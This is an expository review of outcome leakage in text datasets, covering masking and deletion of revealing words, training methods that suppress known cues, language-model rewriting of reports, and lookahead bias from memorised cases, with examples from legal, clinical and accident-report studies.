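In some legal datasets, the input contains the label. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) predicts which laws apply to a case, using two common benchmarks. ILSI has more than 66,000 case descriptions from Indian courts, labeled with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code. ECtHR_B has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each labeled with which of ten articles the state allegedly violated.

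A check of some randomly chosen cases found descriptions that named the labels the classifier had to predict. One Indian case mentioned an arrest under "Sections 302/34 and 452", and its labels were sections 302, 34 and 452. Another named two of its three labels. The check didn't measure how often this happens.

Whether section numbers in the text count as leakage depends on who uses the classifier. In one example, the numbers come from the police report, so a defence lawyer would know them long before the trial, but someone who has not yet gone to the police and wants to know which laws cover her husband's violence would not have them yet.

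Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a fixed character. A more selective rule would have to cover every way judges cite a section, and any citation it missed would reveal a label. Masking every number avoids that risk but also removes dates, ages and sums of money, which Pawar and colleagues consider rarely important for the task. However, one of the human rights cases they quote concerns six men in a cell of 8.7 square metres, and the cell's size is a good reason to consider the article on inhuman treatment.

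Masking article and section numbers can also leave the answer in the text. One European case refers to "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". The title of Article 14 is "Prohibition of discrimination", so a model that has learned what the articles are about can still identify it after the number is masked. If only the digits in "498A" are masked, the remaining "A" still narrows down the section.

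Pawar and colleagues report no scores for their own model without masking, so the effect of the leak on either benchmark is unknown. With masking, their model reached a macro-F1 of 0.763 on ECtHR_B, compared with 0.781 for the best earlier model. They could not tell whether the earlier models had used the masked numbers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### What a mask gives away

Masking a severity word hides the word but still shows that one was there. Suppose severity words occur in 80% of severe reports and 10% of minor ones, and the archive has equal numbers of both. If the builder replaces each severity word with the same mask, 89% of the reports containing a mask are severe, the same share as before masking, so the classifier can learn to treat the mask as a sign of severity.

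Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove that the mark replacing a masked word can itself reveal what kind of document it is in. They use an extreme case in which every document of one kind contains one word from the masking list and the others contain none, so after masking, the mark identifies the kind of document perfectly. The Texas study may have a mild version of this problem, because its mark was an invented word containing "severity" and its paper describes no step that kept this word out of the model's vocabulary.

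The mark is less informative if it also replaces phrases that indicate a minor outcome. If phrases such as "went back to work" occur in 70% of the minor reports and none of the severe ones, independently of the severity words, the mark appears in 73% of minor reports and still in 80% of severe ones. Only 52% of the reports with a mark are then severe. The Texas rule used the same mark for both kinds of phrase to some extent, because it selected phrases with strong scores in either direction.

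Deleting the listed words leaves no marker in their place. For a model that only counts words, Neubrander and colleagues show that deletion completely removes the words' direct signal, provided that the remaining text is related to the label only through legitimate differences between documents. Deletion does more harm with a neural network that reads words in order, because it breaks up sentences and changes their length. Removing whole sentences avoids the broken grammar, but the length of the report may still reveal that its ending is missing.

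A model may also be able to infer masked words from their context. BERT and similar models were trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, as in "An \_\_\_\_ took him to \_\_\_\_". Masking more of the sentence makes the blanks harder to fill, and at some point it is simpler to delete the sentence.

### Deleting valid warnings

Instead of using word lists, a builder might delete whatever text best predicts the outcome. *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak, 2026) describes automatic methods of this kind. One trains a classifier on whole documents, uses it to score each passage, and trains a second classifier to recognise the passages with the most extreme scores. It then deletes every passage above a chosen threshold.

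Deleting the most predictive passages works only if the leaking passages predict the label more strongly than the useful ones do. "He lost the sight in the eye" probably meets this condition. But in the invented archive, "without a harness" was exactly as predictive as "taken to hospital", so no threshold could delete one and keep the other. If an archive has no leak, the method still deletes the most predictive passages, all of which are valid.

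In a simulation by Neubrander and colleagues, removing too much information from the text was no better than ignoring the text. The true effect was 0.5, and an estimate that ignored the text was off by 0.110 on average. Erasing every trace of the treatment that a linear model could detect left the error at 0.110, because it also erased background information that the adjustment needed. Removing only the words that defined the treatment cut the error to about 0.009.

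A safer method described by Daoud and colleagues starts from examples of the unwanted text and deletes any passage that shares enough vocabulary with them. For accident reports, the examples could be hospital letters and compensation decisions. The method would keep "without a harness", since it doesn't resemble a hospital letter, but might delete a sentence about repairing a hospital roof.

Both methods require a threshold, and the right value can't be known in advance. Daoud and colleagues recommend running the analysis at several settings and comparing the results. In their tests, moderate removal worked best. With a classifier, a score that falls steeply after the first few removals and then levels off would suggest a concentrated leak. A steady decline is harder to interpret, because it could come from removing either cues spread through the text or real warnings.

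### Cleaning every split

If the builder cleans only the training reports, the test reports still contain the outcome, and how much this matters depends on the model. A model that counts words ignores words that weren't in its training data, so "hospital" in a test report has no effect if the cleaning removed every use of it from the training reports. A pretrained neural network treats "hospital" as similar to "clinic" and "surgeon", so if either of those words remains in the training reports, "hospital" in a test report can still raise the predicted severity.

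Neubrander and colleagues trained their model on masked text but applied it to the full text, which gave them better estimates than applying it to masked text. They wanted to adjust for background differences between documents, and the full text contains more information about those differences. A forecaster's main score should instead come from text without the outcome.

The builder can run the finished model on the cleaned and uncleaned versions of each test report and see how much the predictions change. If restoring the deleted text moves the predictions towards the correct outcome, the model still responds to that text.

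### An order of work

The methods complement one another, and doing the broad removals first leaves less for the word list to catch.

1. Set aside the test reports, and keep an untouched copy of everything.
2. Drop every field that people fill in after the prediction time, along with titles and summaries.
3. Have people label the passages in a sample of training reports by role. If the archive is too large to label by hand, train a model on their labels, and measure how many event and consequence passages it wrongly keeps.
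4. Delete the passages that the classifier may not use. Split those that mix circumstances with consequences.
5. Search the remaining training text for cues, using the rankings and expert review described earlier. Delete the illegitimate ones, or mask them with a single mark that also covers signs of a mild outcome.
6. Have someone who did not write the rules read cleaned validation reports and guess the outcomes. If a cue turns up, revise the rules and check a fresh sample. Finding none in 100 reports still leaves room for cues in about 3% of them, since a share of 3% would escape a sample of that size about one time in twenty.
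7. Freeze the rules and apply them unchanged to the training, validation and test reports. Count how many reports in each outcome class end up empty, and how much text each class loses.
8. Repeat the dependence tests. Train one model on the deleted text alone and another on the cleaned text, and compare the second with a model trained on the full reports, case by case. Then measure its leakage gap, using the original reports to decide which cases had revealing text. A gap that remains suggests that the rules missed some cues.

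## Training a model not to use known cues

Some revealing text is hard to delete cleanly. "He lost the sight in the eye because he had no face shield" gives both the outcome and a circumstance, and masking a severity word can still show that one was there. If the builder can mark which reports contain a cue, they can instead leave the text alone and change the training so that using the cue does little to improve the model's performance in training.

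### Giving the cue to a weaker model

In a product of experts, a weak model handles the cue so that the main model doesn't have to. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use these steps:

1. Train a small model on the cues alone, like the cue-only baseline described earlier. It gives each outcome *c* a probability *b*(*c*).
2. Freeze the small model. Have the main model read the whole report and give its own probability *p*(*c*).
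3. Multiply the two and rescale, so that the results add up to 1: combined(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *b*(*c*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(*k*) *b*(*k*).
4. Compute the cross-entropy from the combined probability, but update only the main model.
5. Discard the small model and use *p*(*c*) alone.

In the invented archive of 1,000 severe and 1,000 minor reports, "taken to hospital" and "without a harness" each occur in 240 severe reports and 30 minor ones. If the builder names only "taken to hospital" as a cue, the small model learns that the probability of a report being severe is 240/270, or 0.89, with the phrase and 760/1,730, or 0.44, without it. The main model starts at 0.5 for every report, so the combined probability initially equals the small model's.

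As in the report's opening example, each training report changes the weights of its phrases in proportion to *y* − *q*, where *q* is now the combined probability of "severe". The 240 severe reports each raise the weight of "taken to hospital" by 0.11, and the 30 minor ones each lower it by 0.89. The increases and decreases both total 26.7, so they cancel.

| Phrase | Net change in weight, ordinary training | Net change in weight, product of experts |
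|---|---|---|
| "taken to hospital" | 105 | 0 |
| "without a harness" | 105 | 95 |

The main model now learns only the phrase about the harness, which a supervisor could check beforehand. The figure of 95 is based on the assumption that, among reports with the same outcome, a missing harness and a trip to hospital are unrelated.

Clark and colleagues need the same assumption to justify the method. If the cue and the rest of the report are independent given the outcome, then

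P(*c* | whole report) ∝ P(*c* | rest) × P(*c* | cue) / P(*c*)

They leave out the division by P(*c*), which does no harm when the classes are equally common. But if only one accident in ten is severe, the main model will overestimate the risk that an accident is severe, and the builder has to multiply its probabilities by the class frequencies and rescale them to sum to one.

The independence assumption can fail, for example when one remote site sends every injured worker to hospital as a precaution. The main model can learn to lower its own prediction for that site to offset the small model's error. Clark and colleagues produced this fault by adding a token to language inference data. Where the token was random, the main model gave the class indicated by the token a probability of 22.5%, instead of the correct 33%.

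Clark and colleagues' remedy is to raise *b*(*c*) to a power that the main model learns to set for each case, which controls how much the small model counts. On test data where the token had become uninformative, accuracy was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the learned power. On some other datasets, the main model set the power close to zero and learned to rely on the cue. They added a penalty to prevent this, but chose its strength on the test set, so those results are probably too favourable.

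### An adversary that looks for the cue

Adversarial removal works on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network turns a report. One part of the network, *F*, produces the representation, and a classifier, *C*, predicts the outcome *y* from it. A third part, the adversary *D*, tries to work out from the same numbers whether the report contained the cue, *z*. The adversary trains to reduce its own loss, while *F* and *C* train to reduce

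*L*(*C*(*F*(*x*)), *y*) − λ *L*(*D*(*F*(*x*)), *z*)

*L* is the cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight on hiding the cue relative to predicting the outcome. A gradient reversal layer lets all three parts train together. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient that comes back, so training changes *F* to increase the adversary's loss.

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied this to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. To find the cues, they fitted small decision trees to the words in the facts sections, removed the words the trees had used, and fitted new trees. An expert on the Court from the team then classified these words as legally relevant or irrelevant.

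For the task of predicting whether the Court found any violation, her list of irrelevant words included "represented", "lawyer" and "national". These words correlated with the outcome because of the layout of the documents. Of the 3,549 training cases without a violation, 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without examining the merits. Almost all of these texts open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, "represented" appears in 68% of the cases without a violation and 17% of those with one. Inserting the word into a text about a violation changed the model's prediction.

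The same difference in layout made paragraph numbers start lower in inadmissible cases, so Santosh and colleagues deleted the numbers. A model trained with the numbers had relied heavily on them, since its macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2 on test texts without them. A new model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, which shows that they were not needed.

The team then trained adversaries against the listed words, the length of the text and the state that the applicant was suing. The words and paragraph numbers partly reveal the outcome, because the layout depends on whether the Court admitted the case. The state does not leak the outcome, since it is already named on the application. The team excluded it because a judge should not decide a case by the country's name.

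The table compares the model without paragraph numbers to the same model with all three adversaries. For a case in which an expert had marked k paragraphs as relevant, Santosh and colleagues took the k paragraphs that most influenced the model. Agreement with experts is the percentage of these that the expert had marked.

| Task | Macro-F1 without adversaries | Macro-F1 with adversaries | Agreement without | Agreement with | Agreement by chance |
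|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 82.7 | 81.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 |
| Articles alleged | 66.9 | 66.8 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Articles violated | 58.4 | 58.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 67.3 | 69.3 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

The scores hardly changed, and agreement with the expert rose by three or four points on each task. With at most 50 marked cases per task, the gain was statistically significant on the first three tasks but not the fourth. More than half of the paragraphs the models relied on were still unmarked by the expert, and Santosh and colleagues suspect that the models had partly shifted to other, unlisted cues. All the test texts came from finished judgments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adversaries would improve a forecast.

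### Penalising dependence on the cue

A builder can also add a penalty to the training loss whenever predictions vary with the cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that changing the cue, with everything else fixed, should leave the prediction unchanged. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a report, so they derive conditions that a builder can check without them. With *f* for the prediction, *Z* for the cue and *Y* for the outcome, the two penalties are

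marginal = MMD(*f* given *Z* = 0, *f* given *Z* = 1)

conditional = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> MMD(*f* given *Z* = 0 and *Y* = *y*, *f* given *Z* = 1 and *Y* = *y*)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. The marginal penalty pushes the model to give the same distribution of predictions to reports with and without the cue. The conditional penalty does this only among reports with the same outcome.

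The choice between the marginal and conditional penalties depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label. If the label caused the text, the conditional penalty is correct. In the invented archive, 89% of the reports with "taken to hospital" are severe, compared with 44% of the others. A perfect forecaster that ignored the phrase would still predict "severe" more often for the first group, and the marginal penalty would raise its loss even though its predictions were correct.

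The other direction is less intuitive. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where the votes are a response to the text. The prediction should not depend on whether the review is positive. Suppose book reviews tend to be positive, and people who buy books also vote more freely. A positive review then needs less quality to collect votes, so among the reviews voted helpful, the positive ones are on average slightly worse. A model that judged only quality would satisfy the marginal condition but fail the conditional one. (If the link between tone and votes came from how someone selected the reviews, the conditional penalty could be right here too.)

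The wrong penalty can do harm. In one test on Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues used the product's category as the label, which influences what reviewers write. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did. The penalty that suited this setup gave the best accuracy when the relationship between tone and label changed, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

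In a post-hoc narrative, the circumstances help cause the injury and the injury causes the sentence about the hospital, so neither case fits exactly. If the trip to hospital depends only on the severity of the injury, then among equally severe accidents the circumstances are unrelated to the trip, as the conditional penalty requires. The remote site that sends everyone to hospital would violate that requirement.

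The conditional penalty is the better starting point for most accident reports, even if a clerk coded the severity from the finished report. In that case the text caused the label, which might seem to call for the marginal penalty, but that penalty assumes the legitimate part of the text is unrelated to the cue. Dangerous jobs put workers in hospital more often, so the marginal penalty would suppress part of the warning the foreman needs. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much when the assumption of no relationship fails. The same reasoning applies to adversaries. Those in the human rights study did not receive the outcome, so they enforced the marginal condition. An adversary that also receives the recorded outcome during training enforces the conditional one.

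A builder can't avoid the choice by imposing both conditions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for signals that a linear model can detect, and the archive illustrates why. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the average prediction for severe reports and *m*<sub>0</sub> the average for minor ones, and suppose the phrase makes no difference to either. The average prediction is then 0.89*m*<sub>1</sub> + 0.11*m*<sub>0</sub> for reports with the phrase and 0.44*m*<sub>1</sub> + 0.56*m*<sub>0</sub> for the rest. The difference is 0.45(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>), which is zero only if the model gives severe and minor reports the same average prediction.

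He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. To protect privacy, the model had to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Removing all information about the tube (marginal removal) made the diagnosis less accurate. Removing only the information that the diagnosis didn't already give (conditional removal) recovered most of that loss and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis.

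### Cues that settle the outcome, and cues nobody has named

All of these methods work poorly on a phrase such as "lost the sight", which appears only in severe reports. In a product of experts, the small model predicts the outcome of those reports with near certainty, so the main model learns almost nothing from them, even about face shields. To keep an adversary from recognising the phrase, the representation must also hide that the case was severe. The conditional penalty can't compare minor reports with and without the phrase, because no minor reports contain it. Veitch and colleagues' proof that their approach gives the best worst-case predictions requires overlap, meaning that every value of the cue occurs with more than one outcome. Explicit statements are usually the easiest text to delete, so it makes sense to delete them first and use these methods for weaker cues.

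Training a model not to use a known cue requires the builder to name the cue in advance. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) removes this requirement by training on data from several environments, such as different companies, and favouring patterns that hold in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the link between the cue and the label has to vary across those environments. If every company's reports end with the injury, IRM gives no basis for rejecting the ending as a cue.

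### Recent tests

Recent comparisons give modest support at best. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 alternatives to ordinary training on two sets of clinical notes and one of online hate speech. The cue was each text's source. In training, the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in testing this was reversed. The table gives accuracy on the combination of source and outcome that the model handled worst.

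| Training method | Predicting death from hospital notes | Average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Adversary | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Adversary, conditional on the outcome | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| MMD penalty | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Dropping cases until source and outcome are unrelated | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Dropping cases was the simplest method and did best. In the invented archive, keeping only 24 of the 240 severe reports that mention a trip to hospital would leave the phrase in about 3% of the reports in each class. This method also requires a phrase to appear in both classes, since balancing "lost the sight" would mean dropping every report that contains it.

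Products of experts had mixed results in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). With BERT, one version raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on inference questions designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut. On toxic comments, the plain product raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 66.0%, but retraining only the model's final layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) adds little, because its method only reweights examples and its test data contain the same shortcuts as its training data.

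None of these 2026 tests concerns outcome leakage. The discharge study by Cho and colleagues does, but it masks words instead of using any of these methods.

An ordinary test on finished reports can't show whether the training worked, because a model that has stopped using the cue should do worse on them. In Clark and colleagues' planted-token test, the learned power cut accuracy from 87.9% to 77.7% on data where the token still worked, but raised it where the token did not. A similar drop on accident reports could mean that the method had succeeded or that it had damaged the model. To find out which, the builder has to test the model on pre-outcome text, such as job plans, and compare it with one trained ordinarily and one trained on cleaned reports. If it does no better there than the model trained on cleaned reports, the latter is preferable because it is simpler.

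## When a language model writes, cleans or classifies the narratives

A language model can summarise a case file, remove the outcome from a finished report, or predict the outcome without training on labelled cases. However, a summary can include the outcome from the file, a rewrite can add hints of the outcome that were not in the report, and a model used as the classifier may have memorised the case from its training data.

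### Summaries written from the whole file

Like a safety officer, a model that summarises a complete file selects facts from a text that includes the outcome. Telling it to leave out the outcome helps only partly. A model given that instruction wrote the tribunal summaries, and readers still marked a leak in about a quarter of the claims.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model summarised 500 US appeals court decisions. The prompt instructed it to change the names, present each side's best arguments with equal strength, and avoid hinting at how the majority ruled. Asking for equal strength makes sense because judges often describe the losing argument only to reject it. But o1 had to reconstruct that argument from the judge's description, so some of the imbalance may remain.

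In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited narratives that a language model had generated. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn counsellors' notes on 224 students at a Chinese university into 981 invented counselling conversations. They then trained classifiers on the conversations for 179 of the students to predict each student's diagnosis and its severity, and tested them on the other 45.

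The audit first searched for label codes and complete label names and found none. It then searched for a true diagnosis near a severity word, as in "moderate depression", and found this for 14 students (6%). Diagnostic wording such as "diagnosed with" or "the scale suggests" appeared for 47 students (21%).

Masking these expressions hardly changed the scores. The best classifier's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.738. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different cut-offs and suits rare labels, changed by at most 0.005, and the largest change was an increase. Chen and colleagues conclude that direct diagnostic wording was not the only source of the predictions.

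The audit supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The generator received each student's diagnosis, and a supervising model checked every exchange against the label and rewrote those that didn't fit. Chen and colleagues did this to stop the generator from turning mild anxiety into suicidal thoughts. However, the label could also shape which symptoms a student mentions, and checking the text for a list of diagnostic words wouldn't detect that.

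Chen and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the training students, which cut the average AUROC to 0.509. This shows that the conversations correspond to the labels, but a conversation written to fit a label would correspond to it too. It would be more informative to compare the results with those of classifiers trained on the counsellors' original notes and on conversations generated without the diagnosis. If the scores fell when the generator didn't have the diagnosis, the difference would estimate how much the label had added to them.

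When a language model writes a summary meant to support a forecast, the safest solution is to give it only documents stored before the prediction time, so that it has no outcome to pass on.

### Cutting a report back to the moment before the event

When only the finished report exists, a language model can cut it back to the circumstances. This suits reports that tell the story out of order, where cutting at a fixed point fails. A builder could use an instruction like this:

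> Keep everything that was already true before the accident began, wherever the report mentions it. Delete everything else. Do not add, explain or reword anything. List separately any statement whose timing is unclear.

The last sentence covers statements such as "the guard had a crack in it". The crack may have been there for weeks, or the flying disc may have caused it. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark built from hospital meetings about cancer treatment, keeps statements whose timing nobody can determine. This saves useful information but can let a leak through, so for a forecaster it is better to have a person decide whether to keep each statement.

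The model should not receive the recorded label, the title or any coded field. Even then, it can still see the outcome, because the report itself states it. It might keep a mention of a missing face shield in a report of an eye injury but drop it from a report of a broken toe. Dividing the work between two models reduces this risk. The first marks the passages to keep, and the second receives only those passages and repairs the grammar. The second model can't add hints about an injury it hasn't read about, although the first model's selection may still contain some.

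*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite 13,092 medical cases because some of the originals included the diagnosis or the results of confirmatory tests. The model had the full source reports while rewriting, so it was not blind. Automated checks and model reviews of a sample then searched for remaining cues.

### Checking for invented details

Language models sometimes add details when they clean a report, and these details can introduce a new leak. A model that has read about the shattered disc might write that the disc was worn, because that would explain the accident. *OpenTumorBoard* sorts edits into five classes, shown here with examples invented for the grinder report.

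| Class of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Pure deletion | The last four sentences are gone |
| Recorded facts in new words | "He had no face shield on" |
| Negative that the report never states | "Nobody had inspected the disc" |
| Unsupported new fact | "The disc was worn" |
| Altered fact | "The pipe was at waist height" |

For case summaries and image captions, *OpenTumorBoard* accepts only pure deletions. This prevents invented text, but a deletion can still change the meaning. Suppose a report reads "The site had bought a new grinder in May. The old one shattered. It had no guard." Deleting the middle sentence makes the report say that the new grinder had no guard. *OpenTumorBoard*'s second reading caught mistakes of this kind, as well as facts that an edit had removed from one place but left in another.

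A second language model can do some of the checking. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 to check that consumer complaints rewritten in another style still contain the same facts. The models are instructed to compare amounts, dates, the order of events, who did what, whether something happened and how certain the writer was. Anyone adapting this check for accident reports would have to change the rule on omissions, because the model that cleans the reports is supposed to remove the injury but keep details such as an overhead pipe.

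The check has to cover added facts as well as contradictions. Chen and colleagues report that 99.83% of the facts in their generated conversations were faithful to the notes, but they counted a fact as unfaithful only if it contradicted a note, so an invented symptom that fit the diagnosis would not have lowered the score.

People should read a sample too. For *MedReaMM* (2026), a set of diagnostic cases that Claude Sonnet 4 extracted from published reports, three annotators independently judged whether each case leaked the answer. *MMRareBench* (2026), which covers rare diseases, runs an automated audit before the human check. The audit removed about 30% of the candidate items, but it also rejected items for damaged images or formatting errors, so 30% is not a leakage rate.

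### Testing whether the outcome is still recoverable

A reviewer who looks only for direct statements will miss most implicit cues. Zhu and colleagues reproduce a filter from DiagGym, a system for simulating diagnostic cases. The filter rejects a summary only if the diagnosis appears "without any reasoning". A summary that mentions black stools would pass, even though black stools strongly suggest bleeding in the gut.

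In a stricter check, a second model tries to work out the hidden information, and the cleaning is repeated if it succeeds. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to hide the identity of companies in transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. GPT-4o-mini masked the names, a separate model call tried to identify the company and date, and if either guess was right, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the text. This continued for at most three rounds. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 9% of transcripts, compared with 67% when a simpler program had only replaced names, numbers and similar items with placeholders.

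The same loop needs to be changed before it can be used to hide outcomes. A second model should not be able to guess a company's name from a well-masked text, but it will sometimes guess severity correctly even if the cleaning is perfect, because legitimate circumstances do predict severity. Suppose 70% of accidents during overhead cutting are severe, so the second model answers "severe" for all of them. If the builder discards every report it guesses correctly, only the minor overhead-cutting accidents remain, and a classifier trained on them would learn to associate overhead cutting with minor accidents.

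The second model should therefore quote the words behind its guess. The builder cleans the report again only if those words describe something that happened after the prediction time. The builder can also compare the model's overall accuracy on the rewritten reports with its accuracy on reports that people have cleaned carefully. A clearly higher score on the rewrites would suggest that they contain extra hints.

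Studies from 2025 and 2026 describe checks like these more often than they measure how much outcome leakage a rewrite removes. Wu and colleagues report some of the clearest figures, but these concern identities rather than outcomes.

### A prompted model can still read the answer

Some developers skip training and ask a language model how severe the accident was. Because the model has seen no labelled reports, it can't have learned shortcuts specific to the archive, such as a standard opening sentence that happens to go with one outcome. But it can still read the outcome from a sentence like "He lost the sight in the eye". Pawar and colleagues make the same point about section numbers left in case descriptions, which a prompted model can copy into its answer.

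*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured this with nine prompted models and court decisions from five countries. Most of the tasks involved identifying facts about the document, such as which kind of court had issued it. In one Dutch task, where the models had to tell judgments from advisory opinions, a keyword search was right 96% of the time because the documents usually name their type.

Ovcharov then masked the names of the possible answers and asked the same models again. On the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1. Ovcharov explains that the models that still did well after masking relied on another clue, the name of the office that writes all the advisory opinions. Across six tasks, masking significantly lowered accuracy in 39 of 54 combinations of model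 and task.

These labels describe the documents rather than the outcomes, but a sentence stating the outcome would be just as easy to read. Only one task involved predicting the outcome, and it used the facts sections of French decisions, with the ruling removed. On that task, the keyword search did no better than always giving the most common answer, which was right 32% of the time. The best model was right 44% of the time.

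Deleting the ending works much better than telling the model to ignore it. The students in Fischhoff's experiments also struggled to ignore an ending they had been told.

### When the model remembers the case

Removing the outcome from a text doesn't prevent leakage if the model's training data included it. Language models train on large collections of text that include court judgments, news and encyclopedias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that these collections often contain both news of an event and later articles about its consequences, so a model can learn the two together. Watson and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk for published judgments. A company's internal accident reports are less likely to be in the training data, although newspapers may have covered a fatal accident.

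Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give a definition. They split an outcome *Y* into two parts:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the best possible prediction from the text and everything known at the time, and *ε* is the part of the outcome nobody could have predicted. A genuine forecast cannot correlate with *ε*, so a model whose predictions do has information from the future, which is lookahead bias. In the grinder example, suppose one in ten accidents with the same two opening sentences is severe. A model that gives 90% to the severe ones and 2% to the others must be using something other than those sentences.

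To test for this, Sarkar and Vafa checked whether Llama 2 would mention events nobody could have predicted. They gave it the opening remarks of 1,000 earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. When they instructed it to consider only information up to the call, 6.8% of its answers still mentioned COVID-19, which had not yet been named at the time of the calls. Without that instruction, 12.2% did.

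In another test, Llama 2 had to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. In very close races, where a forecast should do little better than a coin toss, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. This accuracy may have come partly from ordinary target leakage rather than memory, since a biography downloaded after an election may mention who took office.

These tests can detect lookahead bias but can't rule it out. A model that never mentions COVID-19 may still predict more trouble for airlines because its training data covered the pandemic.

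### Hiding names and dates

A common way to test whether a model has memorised cases is to disguise them and see whether its score falls. Arvin (2025) tried this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what earlier court cases had decided. GPT-4o-mini replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, and GPT-4o answered both versions. Macro-F1 fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of the answers stayed the same. Arvin takes this as some evidence against memorisation but calls it inconclusive.

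One reason for caution is that GPT-4o might still have recognised a case without its name, because the facts and legal reasoning stayed in the text. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 could still identify the company in 70% of them. Removing product names as well lowered this only to 61%. Another reason is that some of the roughly 640 answers that changed in Arvin's study would probably have changed after any rewording.

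A lower score after hiding names and numbers is also hard to interpret, because they can be legitimate evidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a layoff of 10,000 people may signal collapse at a struggling retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology firm. The two announcements look the same once the name and number are hidden.

Wu and colleagues measured this loss on earnings calls held after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered what followed. The model scored how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded. When it read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 or 4.9 points for the two disguised versions. The difference therefore reflects lost information. Scores from the original text were no more predictive for earlier calls, so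 Wu and colleagues found little sign of lookahead bias in this task.

### Comparing cases before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. If the model does much better on cases decided before that date than on later ones, it may have memorized the earlier cases.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 questions were known before every model's cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 became known only after the latest cutoff. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions, but 33% on politics and geopolitics.

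Asking models to write out their reasoning did not eliminate lookahead bias. Among models specially trained to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations did not mention later events, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. A builder therefore can't rule out lookahead bias by reading a model's explanations.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. These fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 compared with 0.21. This is good evidence that memory affected the scores, though it rests on two models and inexact cutoff dates. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December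 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another.

Ovcharov found much smaller differences in court decisions. All nine models were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, but only by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Two models whose cutoffs came before 2025 lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than some models with later cutoffs, which suggests that accuracy fell because the newer decisions were a little harder. However, most of the tasks involved identifying something like the type of court, and a model that can read this in the text gains nothing from remembering the case.

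Similar scores on cases from before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. Sarkar and Vafa explain that the later cases may happen to be easier to predict, which would hide the advantage of memorization on the earlier ones.

Combining the two tests removes some of this ambiguity. The figures below are invented.

| Cases | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
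| Before the cutoff | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| After the cutoff | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

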